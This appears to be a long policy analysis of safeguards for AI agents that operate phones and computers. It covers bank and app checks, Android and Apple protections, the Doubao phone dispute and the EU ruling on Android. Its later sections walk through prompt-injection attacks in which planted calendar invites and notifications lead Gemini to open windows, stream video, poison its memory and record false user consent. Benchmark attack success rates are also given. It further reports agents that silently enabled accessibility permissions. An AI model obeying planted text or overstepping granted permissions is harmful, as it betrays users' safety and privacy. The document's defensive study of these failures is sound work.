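Suppose text planted in an email describes a stranger as the user's new landlord, and an agent tries to send that person $900. The operating system can tell at most that a banking app is about to make a payment. The bank can check whether the customer has paid that account before, whether $900 is a normal amount for them, and whether other customers have reported the account for fraud. It also knows how long it has to recall the money. A shop knows whether it has dispatched an order, and a messaging service knows whether deleting a message removes one person's copy or everyone's. Apple's schemas describe kinds of action, so they can't contain facts that differ from one customer to the next.

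Liu Xingliang, head of the Chinese research institute DCCI, explained why banks are cautious in 金融科技日报's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026). People can redo most mistaken taps, but they often can't withdraw a transfer or a securities trade in time. A bank also has to judge whether an instruction reflects what the customer really wants. If it judges wrongly, there are no mature rules for dividing the loss among the bank, the user, the AI developer and the phone maker, according to 中国宁波网's *豆包手机助手：主动对银行、支付等金融类应用限制相关的操作能力* (2026). A bank that may have to bear the loss has a fair case for setting the conditions for the payment.

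A check on the bank's own servers also applies to every request, whether it comes from an agent in a Windows container, from Gemini tapping a phone screen, or from a script on a computer the bank has never seen. The bank doesn't need to know how the agent works, and a deceived model can't switch the check off. A container on a laptop has no effect on an order from the same person's phone. But only checks on the server cover every request. A warning that exists only in the phone app won't appear when an agent uses the bank's website.

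### Safeguards an app can apply

Requiring a fresh fingerprint at the moment of payment protects better than relying on the phone being unlocked, because an agent that can tap every button on the screen still can't touch the sensor. A person has to be there, and if the app shows the payee and the amount beside the request, that person has a chance to notice a mistake in either. One-time codes are weaker, because an agent that can read notifications can read the code and type it in.

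A spending limit caps the loss without anyone having to judge each payment. If a shop accepts at most $50 a day from a customer's agents, a deceived agent can waste no more than $50 there that day. The limit has to cover a period, since an attacker could otherwise split a large theft into small payments. Because the customer may have agents on several devices, the shop's server has to keep the total.

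A delay gives people time to notice an action they didn't want. A bank might hold the first payment to a new account for a day and notify the customer at once. Few people would accept a day's wait for a taxi fare, but it suits large transfers or closing an account.

With drafts, the agent prepares an action and a person completes it. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that also hosts shops and other services, began testing an assistant in June 2026. When a user asks for an iced americano, the assistant finds a coffee chain's service inside WeChat and selects the drink. The user then confirms the order and pays by hand, as 数智前线's *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026) reports.

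Undo is a suitable safeguard for deletion, but the app should not let the agent erase anything permanently. Otherwise, a deceived agent could delete the user's photos and then empty the bin.

None of these safeguards depends on recognizing that an agent is acting. They would also limit the damage from a thief or a child holding the phone.

### Hiding a screen from automation

An app can also try to stop other software from reading or operating its screen. Android developers wanted this long before phones had AI agents, because malware was abusing Android's accessibility services. These services let an app read the screen and press buttons for people who can't easily do so themselves, but criminals also use them to steal passwords and make payments.

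AI assistants have used the same services. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents. The agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users and could then see bank-card passwords and chat logs. Some turned the permissions off after finishing a task, while others left them on after hailing a ride.

Android's main defence is accessibilityDataSensitive, a property that developers can attach to any part of a screen, such as an account balance or a payment button. Android Developers' *Enhancing Android security* explains that Android then stops apps with the accessibility permission from reading or operating that part, unless they have declared themselves accessibility tools. A blind customer's screen reader therefore still works. Google's app store rejects apps that make this declaration falsely.

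Developers can get the same protection through an older setting, setFilterTouchesWhenObscured. It makes a button ignore taps while another app's window covers it, so malware can't trick users into pressing a dangerous button by drawing a harmless-looking one over it. Android now also treats anything with that setting as sensitive for accessibility purposes, so apps that already used it gained the new protection automatically.

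A third feature, FLAG_SECURE, keeps a window out of screenshots but doesn't replace the accessibility property. Esper, which manages Android devices for businesses, tested different protections for a login code in a mock authenticator app on Android 14. An accessibility service could read the code despite FLAG_SECURE, and only the accessibility property hid it. A bank therefore needs both, because one agent may work from screenshots and another from accessibility data. The property works only on Android 14 or later, according to Guardsquare's *AccessibilityDataSensitive*, so customers with older phones need some other defence.

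An app's developer chooses these protections, but Android enforces them. Google's description of the accessibility property covers only apps that ask for the accessibility permission. Gemini operates apps through Computer Control, a separate part of Android, so there is little reason to expect the property to stop it. Unlike a bank's server, an app on a phone has to rely on the phone's maker to enforce the developer's choices, and that maker may have built the agent.

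Android can also help protect apps whose developers have added no safeguards. In a test version of Android 17, heise online found that Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, blocked certain apps from using accessibility services. A user who wanted one of those apps had to turn off the whole mode.

### Apple's check before every tool call

A developer who builds an agent into an app can put a check inside the agent's loop. Apple supports this in its Foundation Models framework, which developers use to build such agents.

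Apple's onToolCall hook lets the developer insert code between the model's request for a tool and the executor, the component that runs the tool. The framework always runs this code when the model requests a tool, and the tool can't run until the code finishes. If the code produces an error, the tool doesn't run and control returns to the loop.

Apple demonstrates this with its tea app, Loose Leaf, which checks the name of each tool the agent requests. If the agent requests the tool for ordering tea, the app asks the user to confirm. If the user refuses, an error blocks the order. The developer has to write the confirmation question. All the agent's tool calls pass through this check, including calls to any tools the developer adds later.

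A tool can pass through the check with little scrutiny. Apple's sample code lets every tool except the tea order run immediately, including one that posts to a public feed and could leak private information. A more cautious developer would reverse the rule and have the app ask about every tool except those on a list of harmless ones. If the developer forgot to classify a tool, the app would then ask about it, perhaps unnecessarily, instead of running it unguarded.

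The hook has no effect outside the app's own agent, because the developer attaches it to the profile that defines that agent's model, instructions and tools. When Siri orders tea through an App Intent, the operating system starts the app's code, so Loose Leaf's executor and its check don't run. For that route, the developer would need Apple's automatic confirmation or a call to requestConfirmation. An agent that taps the "Order" button on the screen also bypasses the hook. To cover all these routes, the developer has to put a check in the code that places orders or, better, on the shop's server.

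A companion hook, historyTransform, lets the developer apply spotlighting or redaction to what the model reads. The changes last for only one pass through the loop, so the code must reapply them each time. The hook also lets the developer see which outside content the app's own agent has read. This information isn't available to an app when someone else's agent calls it.

### The ByteDance and ZTE phone

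The companies behind China's largest apps have already had to decide how to respond to an agent that operates their apps without their consent. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of an assistant based on its Doubao model. It ran on the Nubia M153, a prototype phone made by ZTE. The phone cost 3,499 yuan, about $500, and the first batch of roughly 30,000 sold out that day.

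ByteDance had worked with ZTE to give the assistant unusually broad operating-system permissions, including one named INJECT_EVENTS that let it read the screen and simulate taps in other companies' apps. Sacks compares this access to a master key. Other phone makers' assistants have similar permissions, according to 数智前线, but those companies had used them less aggressively.

#### How the apps responded

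Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment after the assistant tried to run the app. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reported that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to disable the assistant before continuing. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no specific action and that the phone might have triggered existing security controls.

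银杏科技's *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (2026) found that 8 of 23 leading apps restricted the Doubao phone. Users could not log in to five of them: the shopping apps Taobao and Pinduoduo, the delivery app Meituan, the payment app Alipay and the ticket seller Maoyan. WeChat, the map app Amap and the ticket seller Damai let users log in but blocked the assistant from acting for them.

ByteDance gave way quickly. According to *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026), it withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat on 3 December and two days later restricted what the assistant could do in finance, games and apps that pay rewards for completing tasks. It also proposed writing rules with app makers. A source familiar with the matter told TechNode that media reports of regulators summoning ByteDance's executives were untrue (*ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone*, 2025). In January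 2026 Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said that recording users' screens and uploading the recordings to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible.

These events support the case for app-side safeguards. Operating-system permissions did not restrain the assistant, because the system's maker had granted them, but the apps' own controls did. However, the apps often blocked their customers along with the agent. According to Sacks, the banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. This also weakens the argument that a bank can recognize what is normal for a customer. If the agent taps and types on the customer's usual phone, much of the evidence available to the bank looks the same, though the bank can still see an unfamiliar payee or an unusual amount.

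#### The second phone

ByteDance's assistant now uses an app's own interface for agents if there is one, and operates the screen only if there isn't. ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, and ZTE's NaviX Ultra, the first phone sold with it, went on sale two days later.

ByteDance also published a protocol, SAEP, that lets developers refuse screen automation for a whole app or only for certain pages and actions. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) adds that developers can set separate limits on screenshots, simulated input and changes to content. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. After that, if a developer had not replied, ByteDance would open the app to the assistant according to the app's level of risk, as 每日经济新闻's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) explained.

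Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counts 151 apps that had refused by the end of the notice period on 14 October, while 中国宁波网 counts 155. They include WeChat, Taobao, Alipay, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the AI assistants DeepSeek and Kimi. People can still use all of these apps by hand. According to ByteDance's website on 21 October, the assistant was also limiting what it does in finance apps generally, including banking, payment and credit.

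In the blocks of December 2025, WeChat's security controls worked without ByteDance's cooperation, whereas a refusal under SAEP relies on ByteDance's own software to obey the list. The apps can still use their older controls, but those can misfire. On 24 September the game Honor of Kings logged out some NaviX Ultra users, although ByteDance said its assistant had performed no operations on the game's systems. By mid-October nobody had confirmed the cause.

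### Uneven checks and missing context

A large bank can afford a fraud department, but a two-person company with a booking app probably can't. If every app makes its own decisions, users get good protection in some apps and almost none in others, and they can't easily tell which apps protect them well.

Even capable companies repeat each other's work. The finance company Revolut had to build its own protection against malware that abuses accessibility services, and one of its engineers told Android Developers that it welcomed the chance to replace this custom code with Android's single-line version. Shared tools can reduce this repeated effort. Apple, for instance, lets developers package their checks as reusable components. But a small developer still has to know that the tool exists and decide to use it, and Revolut's preference for Android's version is an argument for having the operating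 system do more.

An app also has no information about what led an agent to make a request, as in Apple's timer example. People who favour app-side safeguards can answer that a bank can stop a large payment to a stranger without this information, since the payment is suspicious whatever the agent has read. That works for actions that look abnormal, but not when a deceived agent forwards a private document to one of the user's regular contacts, because both the message and the recipient look ordinary to the messaging service.

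### Commercial reasons to block an agent

An app that can refuse dangerous agents can also refuse agents that threaten its business. If an assistant compares products and places the order, the customer no longer browses the shopping app or sees its advertisements. 虎嗅网's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) argues that the app would become little more than a back office that fulfils orders. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University quoted by Sacks, said the ByteDance phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

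The list of refusals partly supports this suspicion. About three quarters of the 151 apps belong to the business networks of Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Meituan, and the first two are building their own agents. 吕 (2026) observes in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* that the refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi also reflect competition over who controls the user's requests. A company worried only about payments could have used SAEP to refuse access to its payment pages and allow the rest. WeChat has a better case for refusing everything, since so many of its pages show private messages.

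The danger can be real even if the companies that refused also had a commercial motive. The banks refused too, though they earn little from advertising to people browsing their apps. ByteDance had a strong interest in keeping its assistant useful, yet it eventually limited the assistant in finance apps itself. Commercial and safety concerns probably both played a part, but the published list doesn't give any company's reasons.

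Leaving the decision to apps disadvantages users who understand the risk and still want the agent's help. Google plans to let Android users choose which apps Gemini may automate, whereas under SAEP a developer's refusal is final. As a compromise, apps can offer agents a limited set of functions. Two days before ByteDance published its list, the Chinese AI company StepFun released a phone, the STEPX Neo, whose agent uses only the interfaces that apps choose to open. Nearly 100 companies agreed to take part. They included Alipay and Meituan, which had both refused ByteDance, so these two companies did not object to agents as such. But the apps also decide what the agent can do. Meituan opened its errand service, which delivers parcels, but kept food delivery closed, so STEPX Neo users still have to order meals from Meituan by hand.

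## Which agents and actions the safeguards cover

An operating system's limits protect the user only from agents and actions that pass through them. A container, for example, doesn't restrict an agent running outside it, even if no program inside could escape. Similarly, Meituan can keep StepFun's agent out of its food-delivery service because that agent uses only the interfaces that apps open to it.

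The two camps first disagree about whose safeguards cover more. One claims wider coverage because an operating system can protect every app on a device, and the other because a bank's server receives payment requests from every device. Both claims depend on whether anyone can bypass the safeguard, which varies a great deal between platforms.

| Safeguard | Who decides whether it applies | What can go around it |
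|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) | The developer of the agent or of the app that runs it | Any program whose developer doesn't use MXC |
| Siri's automatic confirmation | Apple, once an app's developer has adopted a schema | App Intents without a schema, and agents that click |
| macOS permission to control other apps | Apple, for every program | An agent acting inside its own window |
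| Android's permissions for AppFunctions and Computer Control | Google and the phone's maker | Apps that use accessibility services |
| Alexa+ confirmation | Amazon | The same purchase made on another device |

### Optional containers on Windows

Windows runs a program that includes an agent in an MXC container only if the developer has built MXC into the program. Otherwise, Windows starts it like any other program, with the user's own authority. Such programs would also be hard for Windows to identify automatically, because a weather app, like an agent, may send text to a remote server and act on the reply.

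An agent outside MXC may still run in another container. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* describes several on Linux, including NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts an agent's files, processes and network connections. Another, Guardian Shell, enforces its limits in the kernel and needs no changes to the agent's code, so the person running the agent can contain it without waiting for its developer.

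Companies can come closer to making coverage compulsory. Microsoft intends to let corporate IT departments manage MXC policies centrally, and Windows already lets administrators restrict which programs may run. A company could therefore permit only agents that use containers, but most home users have no administrator to set this up for them.

### Partial coverage on Apple's systems and a closed door on Android

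Apple's automatic check covers App Intents that adopt a schema. For any other intent, the app's developer has to add any confirmation request and decide whether the intent works on a locked phone. Unusual actions may therefore be the least protected. For example, the developer of an app that opens greenhouse vents may find no schema that fits, although a mistake could kill the plants.

Android is stricter about which agents can act. It reserves AppFunctions for authorized system assistants and Computer Control for preinstalled ones, so an assistant that the user downloads can use neither, however careful its developer is. Android checks every agent that uses these features, largely because it allows so few to use them.

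A downloaded app can still get around this arrangement by asking for the accessibility permission and using it to operate other apps. Accessibility services have no equivalent to Computer Control's limit on the number of apps in a session. Keeping rival assistants out of Computer Control may push some of them towards accessibility services, which are older and riskier.

### What a browser agent escapes

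A browser agent works on websites, often in a browser where the user has already signed in. If it books a hotel on Windows, a container could keep it away from the user's documents, but the booking needs only a connection to the hotel's website, which the policy has to allow. On an Apple device, the agent books by pressing a button on a web page. This doesn't run an App Intent, so Siri's risk evaluation never starts. An agent built into the browser also doesn't need permission to control other apps, because the page is in the browser's own window.

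The same is true on Android, where a browser needs neither AppFunctions nor Computer Control to press a button on a page it is displaying. The app sandbox stops the browser from reading other apps' files, but the only checks on the booking are the agent's own and the hotel's. This is a large gap in the case for operating-system confirmation, because people can shop, bank and send email in a browser.

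### When developers write their own limits

Developers who do use MXC can still undermine it by giving their agents too much access. *Los contenedores de Microsoft para agentes de IA suenan bien* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a sceptical Spanish commentary, compares agents with WordPress plugins, many of which have more permissions than they need. It predicts that companies racing to release agents will favour impressive demonstrations over cautious settings. Small businesses without security staff are the least likely to spend time refining a policy.

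Developers have an incentive to write policies that are too broad, because customers complain as soon as a narrow policy makes the agent fail, while nobody notices an overly broad one until something goes wrong. A written policy at least gives outsiders something to inspect. A reviewer could compare the folders an agent is allowed to change with the folders it actually uses, and ask the developer to explain the difference.

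The commentary also criticises MXC for favouring customers who already pay for Microsoft's management and security products. This is more of a problem for central management, which depends on Microsoft's own services, than for the containers, because their code is public and also runs on Linux and macOS.

If the platform's owner writes the rules, other companies' agents are less likely to get excessive access. But the owner may have its own assistant to promote, and this possibility led to a legal dispute over Android in 2026.

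### The European decision on Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that places special obligations on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), Google must let other developers use features controlled by Android for free, and as effectively as Google's own services do. The European Commission, which enforces the law, opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what this requires for AI assistants. It published draft measures in April and adopted its final decision on 16 July.

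According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 Android features, including voice activation, access to what is on the screen, AppFunctions and Computer Control. The Commission found that many key features were "almost exclusively available to Gemini". Google must open them to assistants that users install themselves, if the user consents, and cannot require a rival to be the phone's default assistant. Most of the changes are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027.

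The Commission did allow Google to require that assistants meet standards of privacy, security and integrity for five sensitive features, including AppFunctions and screen automation. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and independent bodies, as well as Google, will be able to certify assistants. Google must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027 and start accepting applications that day. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

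#### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already had safe access to Android because phone makers vetted them. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) set out the company's case in more detail on 5 August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. Twelve outside security specialists signed the post to support its call for more consultation with experts.

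One of Google's complaints is that it would have to offer any app continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, which it says malware authors want. This access is not among the five features that allow certification. The Commission answers that the user must consent, under the same conditions that apply to Google. That is fair to competitors, but it offers little protection to users whom scammers persuade to consent.

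Google also objects to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give screen automation to any app they like. This is probably its best point, because a check that users can bypass is effectively a default setting, and scammers are practised at talking people through changing settings. But if users couldn't bypass certification, they couldn't choose an assistant that Google had rejected.

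The third objection is that outside certifiers could admit an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". But according to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026), under the decision Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if Google has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

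According to the same analysis, the Commission left Google with too much control. Google may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is much harder to test than whether an app holds a certain permission. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not justify restrictions merely by saying that it didn't trust other companies. The analysis suggests that the Commission may now see agents as riskier than the connected devices in that case.

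Google has appealed the decision to the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds, Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reported at the end of September. The decision is legally binding, but proceedings of this kind cannot lead to fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

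### The dispute over Siri

MacRumors pointed out in *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) that Google launched Gemini's Android features in Europe and is now dealing with the law, whereas Apple held its assistant back. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (8 June 2026) that launching Siri AI on European iPhones would require it to let any virtual assistant control other apps directly.

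Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI while introducing the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that withholding Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only" decision because the law did not prohibit new products, according to AJC's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The Commission also said that Apple had asked for an exemption instead of finding a way to comply, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026).

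These accounts can be reconciled. The law allows Apple to launch Siri AI, but Apple must then share its abilities with competitors. An intermediary could be a good way to meet that duty, because it could apply the same checks to every assistant's requests. But Apple didn't specify in its announcement what the intermediary would check, and 18 months would have given Siri a long head start.

Apple's position on the Mac makes a complete ban look harder to justify. It planned to offer Siri AI to European Mac users from the start, and other companies' agents can already operate Mac apps. MacRumors reported that Google added this ability to Gemini for Mac on 19 November, letting the agent click, type and fill in forms in the background. The Mac example suggests there are options between excluding rivals and giving them unlimited access, though phones may need stricter rules than computers.

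Apple and the EU have since become friendlier. In October, Apple said they were working together "constructively" (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones on 2 November, when mobiFlip guessed in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) that it might arrive in spring 2027.

### Common rules and the gatekeeper's interest

There are good reasons to let the platform's owner set common rules. Users get consistent safeguards, and the owner can withdraw a dangerous agent's access on millions of phones at once, which no app developer can do.

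But a gatekeeper can exclude competitors in the name of safety, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether safety is the real reason. They can check whether the gatekeeper's own assistant has to meet the same standard. Google admits that planted instructions can mislead Gemini too, so a rival's vulnerability to prompt injection can't by itself justify excluding it. Google could much more easily defend a rule that all assistants, including Gemini, must resist a published set of attacks.

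Opening Android to rival assistants could strengthen or weaken its limits on agents. Rivals that now depend on accessibility services could move to AppFunctions and Computer Control, where Android checks every call. But more agents would have powerful access, and some would have weaker defences than Gemini.

### The adoption figures that would help

Adoption figures could settle much of this argument. For Windows, the most useful figure would be the share of agents' file changes and commands that happen inside a container. The anecdotal evidence in *SideKernel* about coding agents suggests that this share is low. Researchers would also need to know how many MXC policies allow access to the whole Documents folder or to any internet address, since containers with those policies protect very little.

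The equivalent figure for Apple's systems is the share of agents' deletions, payments and messages that go through an App Intent with a schema rather than through other intents, clicks or websites. For Android, the relevant data from 2027 will be the number of assistants that apply for certification, the reasons Google or the other certifiers reject some of them, and the number of users who bypass the process. All these figures should count actions rather than installed agents, because one popular agent outside the containers could delete more files than a hundred obscure ones inside them.

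## Whether the safeguards hold when an agent has been deceived

A safeguard on an agent still has to work after planted text has misled the model. Researchers have tested this on Gemini, which is in everyday use, and on many other agents in simulated phones, browsers and offices.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web app, its phone app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They planted text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and the text reached the model when the user asked Gemini about their meetings, messages or files. An attacker needs only the victim's email address to send an invitation.

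The researchers described 14 threats. In one group, an invitation led Gemini to open the windows, turn on the boiler or switch on the lights in an apartment with connected devices. In another, Gemini started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or passed the titles of the user's meetings to an outside server through the browser.

Android's sandbox did not prevent the attacks that used Zoom and the browser. The sandbox keeps Gemini out of Zoom's files, but Gemini was allowed to open other apps, and Zoom could already use the camera. Every program used access it legitimately had, as Hardy's compiler did. The researchers could carry out these attacks only on Android, because they depend on the operating system letting the assistant open apps.

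The researchers rated the threats using a security standard they adapted from the car industry. They took the worst of a threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects as its impact, and estimated its likelihood from six factors, such as the expertise and equipment an attacker would need. They rated four threats critical: opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails, and a worm that would spread by emailing the victim's contacts. Two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. The paper gives the share rated high or worse as 73 per cent, although ten out of 14 is 71 per cent. The ratings reflect how harmful and how easy an attack is, not how often it succeeds.

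The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google then required confirmation for more kinds of sensitive action, including controlling devices and working across apps. It also tightened its checks on web addresses and improved the classifier models it uses to detect planted instructions. Google repeated the original attacks and many variations in its own tests, and was satisfied that the defences worked.

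Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain if an assistant adopted five measures they recommended, such as stopping one tool from triggering another. These ratings were lower, with six threats at medium, four at low and four at very low. The researchers did not run new attacks on Gemini to produce them. They assumed that anyone trying to get past all five measures would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors and perhaps several months.

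### A second attack after Google's changes

Google's actual defences differed from those five measures. Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon found a way past them by trial and error, and had reported it to Google by 17 August 2025. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes the new attack, in which the planted text arrived in phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Gemini can read these notifications aloud. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the attacker did not need a malicious app on the phone, because anyone able to message the victim could plant the text.

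Gemini again opened windows and started a Zoom call. It also saved false information in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to repeat every day, neither of which had happened in the first study. Because Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, a notification on their phone could affect what Gemini later did on their tablet or speaker.

Google's check was meant to ensure that the user had agreed before Gemini operated a device. Planted text could still lead Gemini to record agreement when the user thought they were answering a different question. Both the question and the answer were part of a conversation that the attacker had influenced. Apple's confirmation prompt should be harder to subvert because the operating system presents it separately, after the model has chosen an action. Alexa+ is closer to Gemini because it asks its questions in conversation, but SafeBreach tested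 only Gemini.

On 14 November 2025 Google confirmed that an improved classifier had stopped these attacks. There is no evidence that criminals used them. But a classifier stops only the attacks it recognises, so a later attacker may find wording that it misses.

SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported in January that researchers from the security company Miggo had found another way to attack Gemini through the calendar. They planted text in the description of an invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini could summarise private meetings and put the summary in a new calendar event, according to Android Authority. Google has since added protections. A rule about which apps Gemini may open would not have helped, because Gemini read and disclosed the private information within the calendar.

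A flaw in Gemini on the Android 16 lock screen involved authentication instead. Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026) reported in July that someone holding a locked phone could get Gemini to send text messages without the PIN, and could also restore app permissions that the owner had withdrawn. Google had acknowledged the flaw in May but had not yet released a fix. App permissions are normally a strong limit because Android enforces them from outside the app, but they no longer are if an assistant can change them for whoever is holding the phone.

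All of these flaws were in Gemini. The number of published flaws depends heavily on how many researchers look for them and how much access they have, so this does not show that Gemini is the least safe of the four platforms.

### Phone agents in laboratory tests

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack succeeds, which single demonstrations cannot do. OS-Harm, published in 2025, was one of the first benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety of agents on computers. According to *OSGuard* (2026), OS-Harm covers prompt injection, deliberate misuse and the model's own misbehaviour. *OSGuard* is a benchmark of ordinary tasks with no attacker, so it tests how careful an agent is rather than how well it resists deception.

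*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simulated Android phones with 110 cases in 14 apps. In 75 cases, a misleading pop-up window or text message appeared while the agent was working. In 11, the agent came across sensitive information, such as a password in a note. The other 24 began with a harmful request from the user, so they test whether an agent refuses rather than whether a stranger can deceive it.

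An agent can also escape an attack by being too clumsy to get that far. The researchers therefore left out cases in which the agent failed for reasons unrelated to the attack:

vulnerability rate = (full attack successes + partial attack successes) ÷ (all cases − unrelated failures)

GPT-5 did best, with attacks succeeding fully or partly in 12 of the 73 cases that counted (16.4 per cent), compared with between 40 and 56 per cent for every other model. The agent's own program also affected the rate, but not consistently. Replacing one program with another lowered the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent and raised it for GPT-4o from 50.0 to 54.9 per cent.

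Chen and colleagues then tried two defences inside the agent. Having the agent review its own steps lowered the rate from 54.9 to 48.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 41.7 to 34.6 per cent for GPT-5's chat version. Having it reason for longer did not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was as vulnerable as before and completed fewer tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 55.1 to 60 per cent. All these models are now old, and the benchmark did not test any confirmation or container provided by an operating system.

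Two benchmarks from 2026 found that phone agents were still easy to mislead. *MIRAGE* (2026) planted text in content posted by other users of an app. All five agents it tested were vulnerable, and the attack's success depended more on the app than on the model. The success rate was at least 30 per cent in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, and lower in apps such as WhatsApp and Spotify, where strangers' posts fill less of the screen. This is a good argument for admitting apps to screen automation one at a time, as Google does. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), attacks succeeded in 44.3 per cent of 106 cases against GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model specialised in operating screens. The model completed the user's task in about half of the cases.

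An attacker may be able to hide text in a web page so that the agent reads it but the user never sees it. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), Android's sandbox largely prevents outsiders without special permissions from doing this in phone apps. But it doesn't block a product review or message that an app displays normally, and an agent working through the screen has to read those.

### Newer models

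Models have become harder to deceive, at least with familiar attacks. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, noted that recent papers had reported attack success rates of 42 to 98 per cent, mostly against models that are no longer in use. Saban rebuilt the attacks by hand and tested them on browser agents. None of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which makes a true success rate above 2.6 per cent unlikely. Changing the developer's instructions to the model made no difference, so the resistance probably comes from training.

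The same models did much worse when they wrote software. Attacks planted in skills, which are packages of instructions that extend a coding agent, succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time. Saban attributes this to companies training their models hardest against attacks in the browser, where most attempts occur. A model's good record in a browser is therefore weak evidence that it will resist attacks when it runs commands on someone's computer.

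An attacker can also succeed more often by asking for something close to what the user wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared such attacks with the usual kind, in which the attacker's goal is fixed in advance and unrelated to the user's task. Each cell below gives the success rate with one attempt, followed by the rate with three. All the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

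| Planted goal | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.8% / 2.3% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.7% / 1.5% |
| Close to the user's task, giving a wrong result | 13.7% / 32.4% | 5.4% / 10.9% | 3.4% / 7.5% |
| Close to the user's task, giving a harmful result | 2.1% / 5.7% | 2.1% / 4.1% | 1.4% / 2.8% |

The attacks in the middle row matter most for operating systems because they resemble what Apple calls data poisoning. If planted text changes the account number on a bill the user asked the agent to pay, a container that allows payments will allow this one, and a confirmation prompt will look normal unless the user checks the account. These attacks work best on recent models and are also the hardest for safeguards outside the model to catch.

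Results vary a good deal between benchmarks. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised an average of 19.6 per cent of runs when another model judged the results, and 15.4 per cent under a simpler automatic check. Newer models were not always safer. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 12.6 per cent, lower than the 26.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5 but higher than the 8.4 per cent for the small GPT-5-Nano. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attackers who adapt their text to each model can deceive even the most robust ones.

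### The cost of filtering

A filter examines text for planted instructions before the agent acts on it. Windows has a similar safeguard. Microsoft wrote in June 2026 that its Defender antivirus program protects against prompt injection in real time, but it gave no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without the filter, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but when nobody was attacking, it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attacks that adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without it. Few people would keep using an assistant that completed so many fewer tasks, especially if a persistent attacker could still deceive it.

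How much the user's request leaves to the agent also affects the risk. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the agent to decide what to do, 23.2 per cent for tasks in between, and 13.9 per cent when the user specified everything. People want agents largely to make such decisions for them, so advising users to give precise instructions will have limited effect.

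### A source check built into Android

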